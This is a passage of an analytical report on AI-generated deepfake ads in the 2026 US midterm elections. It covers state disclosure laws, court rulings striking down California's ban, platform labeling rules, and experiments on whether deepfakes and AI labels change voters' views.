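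Most states also exempt satire. Their laws usually cover only fakes realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events happened. That excludes a depiction of Talarico as a vampire, but jokes made with lifelike images are harder to classify.

Some state laws don't cover the races that drew the most attention. Louisiana's labeling law, passed in June 2026, excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake video of a Senate candidate needs no label there. In other states, a sponsor in a Senate race might argue that federal campaign law overrides the state's rule. Many laws apply to campaigns but not to ordinary social media users, Reuters reported, so a supporter can repost a video without the label the campaign would need.

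Enforcement usually depends on the person depicted in a fake ad going to court. In most states, candidates can sue the sponsor to get an ad taken down, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Penalties elsewhere range from small fines to felony charges, but even a successful case may end after the election.

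### Paxton's deepfake under the Texas ban

Texas passed its law in 2019, when making a convincing fake of a politician still took skill. Anyone who makes a deepfake video and gets it published or distributed within 30 days of an election commits a misdemeanor and can face up to a year in jail. The law applies only if the creator intended both to deceive and to either hurt a candidate or influence the result.

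Paxton released his Genesis deepfake of Talarico about two months before the general election, which was too early to break this law, however deceptive the ad was. If the campaign was still paying to show it after October 4, that later distribution would have fallen within the period the law covers.

A prosecutor could then have easily shown that the video depicts a real person doing something that never happened and that the attack ad was meant to hurt its target. Intent to deceive would have been harder to prove, so a conviction would have been far from certain. Paxton's lawyers could have pointed to the AI label at the 20-second mark, to Talarico's real remarks and to the crayon, which few viewers would take literally. The prosecutor could have replied that the label came late and that the ad changed some of Talarico's words without telling viewers which ones.

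The best-known Texas deepfakes all came out before the window opened:

| Ad | Released | Next statewide election | Days before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton: Cornyn and Crockett dancing | mid-January | March 3 primary | about 45 |
| Cornyn: Hunt as a show dog | January 21 | March 3 primary | 41 |
| NRSC: Talarico reading old posts | March 11 | May 26 runoff | 76 |
| Citizens for Sanity: Talarico singing | June 9 | November 3 general | 147 |
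| Paxton: Talarico rewriting Genesis | about September 1 | November 3 general | about 63 |

The law did not prevent the release of these ads, but there's no evidence that the sponsors chose these dates to avoid it. Campaigns often attack early to shape how voters see an opponent, and any of these ads could have kept running into the window.

A Texas bill that would have required disclosure in political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate, leaving what The Texas Tribune called a "free-for-all".

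### Complaints in New York and Oregon

New York has the kind of labeling law that Texas rejected. It requires a disclosure when a political message contains "materially deceptive" media, which broadly means a realistic fake of something that did not happen. The law exempts satire.

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, tested the law with a 43-second ad about the Democratic incumbent, Kathy Hochul. In it, AI-generated versions of Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, introduce themselves while walking through a sunny park. A voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill", apparently imitating a drug commercial. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) reported that small text names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but that nothing in the ad mentions AI.

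The ad seems to meet most of the law's conditions. It is a campaign message, the scene never took place, and Goldin wrote that it looks at first like a typical campaign ad. It therefore needs a label unless it counts as satire. Blakeman called his AI-generated ads humorous, while a spokesman for Hochul called them "straight up lying", according to ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026).

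Both descriptions could be true of the same ad. The drug-commercial format is a recognizable joke, and a viewer who watches to the end will probably get it, but someone who sees ten seconds on a phone might not. The case depends on how closely a "reasonable person" under the law is expected to watch.

In August, the state Democratic Party filed a complaint about Blakeman's AI-generated ads with the New York State Board of Elections (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). No decision has been publicly reported. Unless the board acted without attracting coverage, New Yorkers voted without knowing whether the ads were legal.

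Oregon's labeling law also started slowly. It took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until 2026, according to OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. Election officials then had to decide whether a candidate named Lockwood should have put an AI disclaimer on an ad.

These two complaints are weak evidence of how well labeling laws work. Some sponsors may have avoided complaints by adding labels because a law required them, and others may have broken a law without anyone noticing. But the Wesleyan list included at least 160 unlabeled ads by October, and the lack of reported penalties suggests that sponsors had little reason to fear being penalized.

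### The First Amendment cases

A court struck down one of the most ambitious laws, California's AB 2839. It banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterward, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The law allowed parody if it carried a label.

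Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, sued on September 17, 2024, the day the governor signed the law. The satirical website The Babylon Bee was also a plaintiff. They argued that the state was censoring political speech and forcing comedians to spoil their jokes by announcing them.

California's side argued that a deepfake can do damage before anyone has time to respond. Public Citizen, which supports such laws, warns that a fake could come out hours before an election. Unlike an ordinary false claim, a forged video also seems to let voters see the evidence for themselves. California could also argue that its law targeted malicious deception and did not restrict honest criticism.

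Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes were a real danger but sided with the plaintiffs. In October 2024 he blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). He made the block permanent in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025).

When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that California had less restrictive options, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also held that the law both censored speech and compelled it, since satirists had to add labels they did not want. He wrote that the problems of digital content "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat"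 (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

The central disagreement is about whether replying to a deepfake is enough. A ban looks excessive if Talarico can post a rebuttal within an hour and reach much the same audience, but the state has a stronger case for one if most people who saw the fake never see the rebuttal. The answer probably varies with the size of the campaign. Talarico had millions of dollars for advertising, but a candidate for county office might have no way to reach voters in the last weekend before the election.

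Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large online platforms to block deceptive content about candidates. He ruled on different grounds, finding that the law was overridden by Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed main briefs by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by lawyers for the plaintiffs. No appeals court ruling has been reported.

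A court also struck down Hawaii's deepfake law on First Amendment grounds. Wiley Rein's guide attributes the losses in Hawaii and California to a failure to exempt satire, but California did exempt satire if it carried a label, a requirement the judge found unacceptable. Other states could avoid this problem by exempting satire without conditions.

Laws requiring AI labels on ordinary campaign ads are more likely to survive in court than bans. The Supreme Court has long accepted rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves, including in its 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which otherwise freed outside groups to spend much more on elections. That doesn't settle whether AI labels are constitutional, because a sponsor could argue that disclosing how it made an ad is more intrusive than disclosing who paid for it. California still has a separate law requiring political committees to add the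 words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

Under the court rulings, a state law is easier to defend if it requires proof of intent, applies only shortly before an election and broadly exempts satire, but such a law leaves out most of the 2026 ads. Requiring a simple label on any ad with realistic AI-generated people would cover more of them and restrict speech less than a ban.

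### Google's and Meta's rules

Google and Meta have labeling rules that apply nationwide, including in states without disclosure laws. Since November 2023, Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or altered content. Its rule covers fake depictions of real people and realistic scenes of events that never happened, but exempts minor edits such as color correction and cropping. Advertisers tick a box when they submit an ad, and Google adds the label itself in some formats.

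Meta followed in January 2024 with a similar rule for ads about politics and social issues on Facebook and Instagram. It covers lifelike images, video and audio of real people doing or saying things they didn't, or of realistic people who don't exist and events that didn't happen. Meta shows the disclosure with the ad and in its public ad library, and can reject ads or penalize advertisers who repeatedly fail to disclose. In June 2026, Wiley Rein's guide still listed Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among the platforms with disclosure rules for political ads.

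These rules apply throughout the year, whether or not the sponsor intended harm, and in those respects they are stronger than many state laws. But they rely mainly on advertisers to report their own use of AI, and the companies have the same difficulty as the Wesleyan coders in detecting use that goes unreported.

A platform's label may also appear beside the video instead of in it, and the Wesleyan Media Project has not said whether such a label counts as a disclaimer. If it does not, some of the ads in the 69% did have a notice on Facebook or YouTube. The same ads would have had none on broadcast television, where Google's and Meta's rules do not apply.

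## Whether the ads changed votes

There is no good evidence that AI-generated ads changed the outcome of any race. Republicans paid for most of the ads, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). These results don't show that the ads failed, and experiments suggest that a fake video can influence people even when they know it is fake.

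### Results in the races with well-known ads

James Talarico beat Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, although the NRSC, Citizens for Sanity and Paxton had put out deepfakes of Talarico. Trump carried the state by nearly 14 points in 2024, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*).

Other targets won too. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia beat Mike Collins, who had released the fake video of Ossoff talking about farmers. Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan after The Front Line Action's attack on him. Greg Abbott, who had posted the altered picture of Talarico, lost the Texas governorship to Gina Hinojosa.

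Some races can't be used to test whether the ads changed votes. Democrats won the Senate seat in Maine, but their candidate was Troy Jackson, not Graham Platner, whom the NRSC had attacked. In the Texas Republican runoff, Paxton and John Cornyn had both used AI-generated ads against each other, so a candidate who used them was bound to win.

Spencer Pratt's run for mayor of Los Angeles drew more attention to AI videos than any other local race. Washington Monthly (2026) called the campaign a "pratfall" but cautioned that one mayoral race is too little evidence for broad conclusions. FiftyPlusOne speculated that such videos mostly reach influencers who already like the candidate. The videos can attract donations and followers nationwide, but only people in Los Angeles could vote for Pratt.

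*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who cited a deepfake ad as one reason for his defeat. He may have been right, but losing candidates have a motive to blame an unfair attack.

### Why the results can't settle the question

Nobody observed the same races without the ads, so knowing who won isn't enough to tell whether the ads changed votes. For example, if the ads reduced Talarico's margin from five points to four, he would still have won even though the ads worked.

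Conditions in 2026 also favored Democrats nationwide. They led by 8.9 points in an average of national polls just before the election, and Trump's approval rating had fallen to 31% in a Reuters/Ipsos survey. The war with Iran had begun in February, and by early October 74% of Americans were very concerned about gas and energy prices, up from 43% in January. "It's all against the Republicans," the former Republican strategist Mike Madrid told Mesa. Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, likewise described the vote as a rebuke of the president and his party. Democrats flipped seven Republican Senate seats, including Kansas and South Carolina, where none of the best-known AI-generated ads ran.

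Paxton had problems that could explain his defeat whether the deepfakes helped him, hurt him or had no effect. The Republican-controlled Texas House had impeached him in 2023, though the state Senate acquitted him, and party leaders had warned that nominating him could lose them the seat.

The AI-generated ads were also a small part of what Texans saw. Sponsors spent nearly $590 million on advertising in the primary and general election, according to AdImpact figures from The Texas Tribune cited in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). If AI-generated ads made up the same 2% to 3% of spending as they did nationally, showing them would have cost $12 million to $18 million. Any effect they had would be very hard to separate from that of the other $570 million or so in advertising. Talarico could also afford to respond to them.

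Political ads of any kind usually change few votes. Voters in a big race already receive so many messages that one more, AI-generated or not, is "another drop in the ocean", according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*. An effect of half a percentage point would be hard to detect in a national swing like the one in 2026, but it could decide a very close race. The institute suggests that AI-generated content could have more influence where voters hear little else. That might be truer of a county race than of the Texas Senate race, but little of the $187 million went to small races.

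Even with spending figures for each race, a comparison across states could mislead, because sponsors choose where to advertise. If they spend most on AI ads where their candidate is in trouble, the ads will seem to cause defeats. A sponsor could avoid this problem by showing an ad in randomly chosen towns, then surveying voters both there and in towns where the ad didn't run. No such results appear to have been published for the 2026 ads.

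### The strategists' views

Before the election, political strategists and experts told The Express Tribune that the AI-generated ads appeared to be effective. In late November, NPR's Maham Javaid concluded that the ads had not swayed voters.

The election results are consistent with Javaid's conclusion, but also with the ads having helped Republicans slightly in a terrible year. Republican strategists plan to keep experimenting with AI, which suggests that one bad election will not end the use of AI in ads. Their plans are not evidence of whether the 2026 ads worked, since strategists have a professional interest in new ways of making ads.

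### Do fake videos persuade people?

Randomized experiments provide better evidence of persuasion than election results do. Researchers randomly assign participants to videos, so a difference between large groups is probably due to the videos. The drawback is that participants watch one video, often about an invented person, and answer questions minutes later.

Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed each of them one of four videos, and then asked again. Two videos supported the measure and two opposed it, and each pair had one real video and one deepfake. The real videos and the deepfakes did not differ significantly in how much they changed opinions, KSL reported in *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* in June 2026. Almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real.

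A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that synthetic and real speakers were equally effective, because a study with about 150 people per video can miss a modest difference. The researchers tested whether a synthetic speaker can argue for a policy as effectively as a real one, whereas most political deepfakes are used to make a known opponent look bad.

The experiments in Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) are closer to an attack ad. In the first two, Americans recruited online watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official seems to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by putting another actor's face on the man in the original video. For a control group, they covered the confession with noise from a slot machine. Viewers then rated whether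 the official was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes").

In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who had read a warning that the video was a deepfake still gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The difference is 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The second experiment, with 275 people, also tested the real video and a more general warning that deepfakes exist.

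| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points above that without a warning, and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, which explicitly said the video was fake. More than a third of the effect therefore remained despite the warning. The exact fraction is uncertain because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the difference between the warned group and the control group, 0.60 standard deviations, was statistically significant.

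A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video made from scratch with generative AI, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. People who had read the warning gave the fake an average score of 1.04, while those who saw the real video without a warning gave that video 2.00, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. The experiment had no control video, so it couldn't measure how much of the fake's influence remained after the warning.

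Even participants who believed the warning tended to rely on what they had seen in the video. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some participants treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Participants also knew almost nothing else about the official. Texans had months of news about Talarico, and most had a party preference, so a deepfake would probably influence them less. But the warnings in the experiment were much harder to miss than the faint label on most of the NRSC's Talarico video.

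*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime. Giving viewers extra reasons to distrust the witness did not make the deepfake warning work better. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an ad's emotional impact can last even if voters recognize the ad as synthetic.

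AI may still produce weaker ads than people do. Syracuse University professors and the research firm Ipsos tested ten AI-generated commercials and ten human-made ones on 3,000 US consumers (Greenwood, 2026, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*). The AI ads scored about 14% lower on short-term effectiveness and 17% lower on long-term brand value. Only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI-made ad with some confidence, so dislike of AI probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

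The AI-generated commercials did best when they presented a simple problem and solution, and worst when they told a story. A blunt attack ad may therefore lose less from being AI-generated than these averages suggest, but the study covered only commercial brands.

### Do voters punish the sponsor?

An ad can persuade some viewers and still lose its sponsor votes if others resent being deceived. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), the largest recent test of this, found no drop in popularity for parties that used AI to deceive. It reports a survey of 1,199 Americans about different uses of AI, followed by two experiments. The first, with 1,985 people, tested how various uses affected political attitudes. The second, with 4,451 people, tested whether deceptive use made a party less popular.

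People strongly disapproved of deception, but the party's favorability did not drop significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents. A sample of that size would probably have shown a large drop, but it could have missed a small one. Deceptive use did increase support for strict AI regulation, including a ban on all AI development. Deepfakes may therefore do more political harm to AI companies than to the parties that use them.

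In an older experiment, from 2024, researchers at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," Scott Brennen, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers who saw the disclaimer rated the sponsoring candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. After attack ads, they were more likely to think worse of the attacker than of the target.

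Both results can be right. Most Americans have firm opinions of the Republican and Democratic parties, and one more dirty trick is unlikely to change them. A viewer who has never heard of a candidate has little to judge them by except the ad and its label. If this accounts for the difference, backlash is a bigger risk for unknown candidates in primaries and local races than for a party committee in a Senate race. It would also help explain why the NRSC could keep using deepfakes with little apparent fear of the consequences.

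### Whom a label hurts

Political consultants have tested disclaimers on a mock ad in which a mayoral candidate promotes himself and criticizes his opponent. One version was conventional, and the other used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with and without a disclaimer and recorded their reactions as they watched.

Approval of the message "declined sharply" when an AI disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust more, and many viewers did not notice those in smaller type. People familiar with technology reacted less strongly.

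This study is hard to evaluate because the magazine didn't report the number of viewers or the size of the drop. It also came from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members would have to label their own ads. But the finding that a label hurts the ad's sponsor matches the New York University experiment, and the label would hurt an honest sponsor as much as a deceptive one.

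FiftyPlusOne used the consultants' study to argue that an AI-generated ad may protect its target. A viewer who sees a disclaimer on the ad of Talarico singing may become more skeptical of the claim that he supports gender transition for children, and may then doubt a more credible ad that makes the same claim. The argument is plausible, but the study tested a mock mayoral ad that didn't impersonate an opponent. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that the accusation would still have some influence on viewers.

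Labels seem to have much less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about one of four public policies. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. PsyPost reported that the labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was, even though 92% believed the label they saw. Older people were more likely to react badly to the AI label.

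Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited wider effects. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments with political images, in which labels made people think humans were less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change how true people thought the image was or whether they intended to engage with it.

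The difference may come from what people are judging. An argument for a policy can be sound whoever wrote it, so readers have little reason to reject it because of its author. When a candidate speaks to the camera, viewers are also judging whether the candidate is honest, and an AI disclaimer is directly relevant to that judgment. However, the experiments used different materials and questions, and none tested this explanation directly.

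In any case, labels can't have cost sponsors many votes in 2026, because about 70% of the AI-generated ads had no disclaimer.

### What voters think of AI in campaigns

In a Marist poll in March 2026, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne. Views of AI in general also leaned negative but were more divided. In a Siena University and New York Times poll in May, 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good, 35% called it mostly bad, and 45% called it neither. Only 10% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said AI was having a positive effect on society.

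News coverage may have shaped these opinions more than personal experience did. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* reports a survey of 1,000 US adults about the 2024 election, in which four in five had some worry about AI and election misinformation. People who used tools such as ChatGPT were neither more nor less worried, but those who followed the news, particularly on television, tended to worry more. Jungherr and colleagues found that almost 64% of 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections discussed deception, while under 9% discussed using AI to run campaigns or reach voters.

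These polls are a poor guide to how people will vote. Someone can dislike deepfakes and still care more about gas prices, or prefer the party that made the deepfake. Asking people about AI also makes them think about it, while viewers of an unlabeled ad may never wonder whether it used AI.

### Doubt about genuine footage

AI-generated ads could do harm without changing any votes if they make people distrust real recordings. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told Axios that the main danger was "bad actors" dismissing something real as a deepfake, rather than fakes fooling people. Researchers call the benefit liars get from this distrust the "liar's dividend".

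Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment shows how warnings about deepfakes could make people doubt real videos. Viewers who were falsely told that a real confession video was a deepfake gave it an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 among viewers who got no warning. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the rating to 1.49, a statistically significant drop of 0.60 standard deviations. In the third experiment, belief in the real video averaged 1.56 with the false warning and 2.00 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

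A guilty politician might benefit from calling a real recording fake. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because a warning from researchers is more believable than a denial from the person in the video, and because reporters can look for the original recording or witnesses.

Participants in the Utah study identified the real videos as real only half the time. The rest of the time, they thought the videos were fake or were unsure. This is not evidence that AI-generated ads made people more doubtful, because the researchers had asked them to look for fakes and had no comparable figure from before such ads became common.

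In the image experiments, seeing labeled AI images gave people some reason to assume that later images without labels were real, but it also made them more skeptical in general, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Effects on news organizations may be small too. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article with either a real photo or an AI-generated one. On average, the type of image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter, and participants remembered poorly where the image had come from.

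Gueorguieva and colleagues write that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of any one candidate. The research they cite for this appears to be by Jungherr and colleagues, who measured the popularity of parties that used deception. Evidence that those parties stayed popular does not show that their targets did too.

Many of the 2026 ads mixed real quotations with invented ones. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that voters would have "a harder and harder time telling truth from fiction". Voters who learn that Paxton's Genesis video is fake may wrongly conclude that Talarico never made any of the remarks in it. No published survey appears to have followed the same voters through the 2026 campaign to see whether their trust in genuine footage fell.
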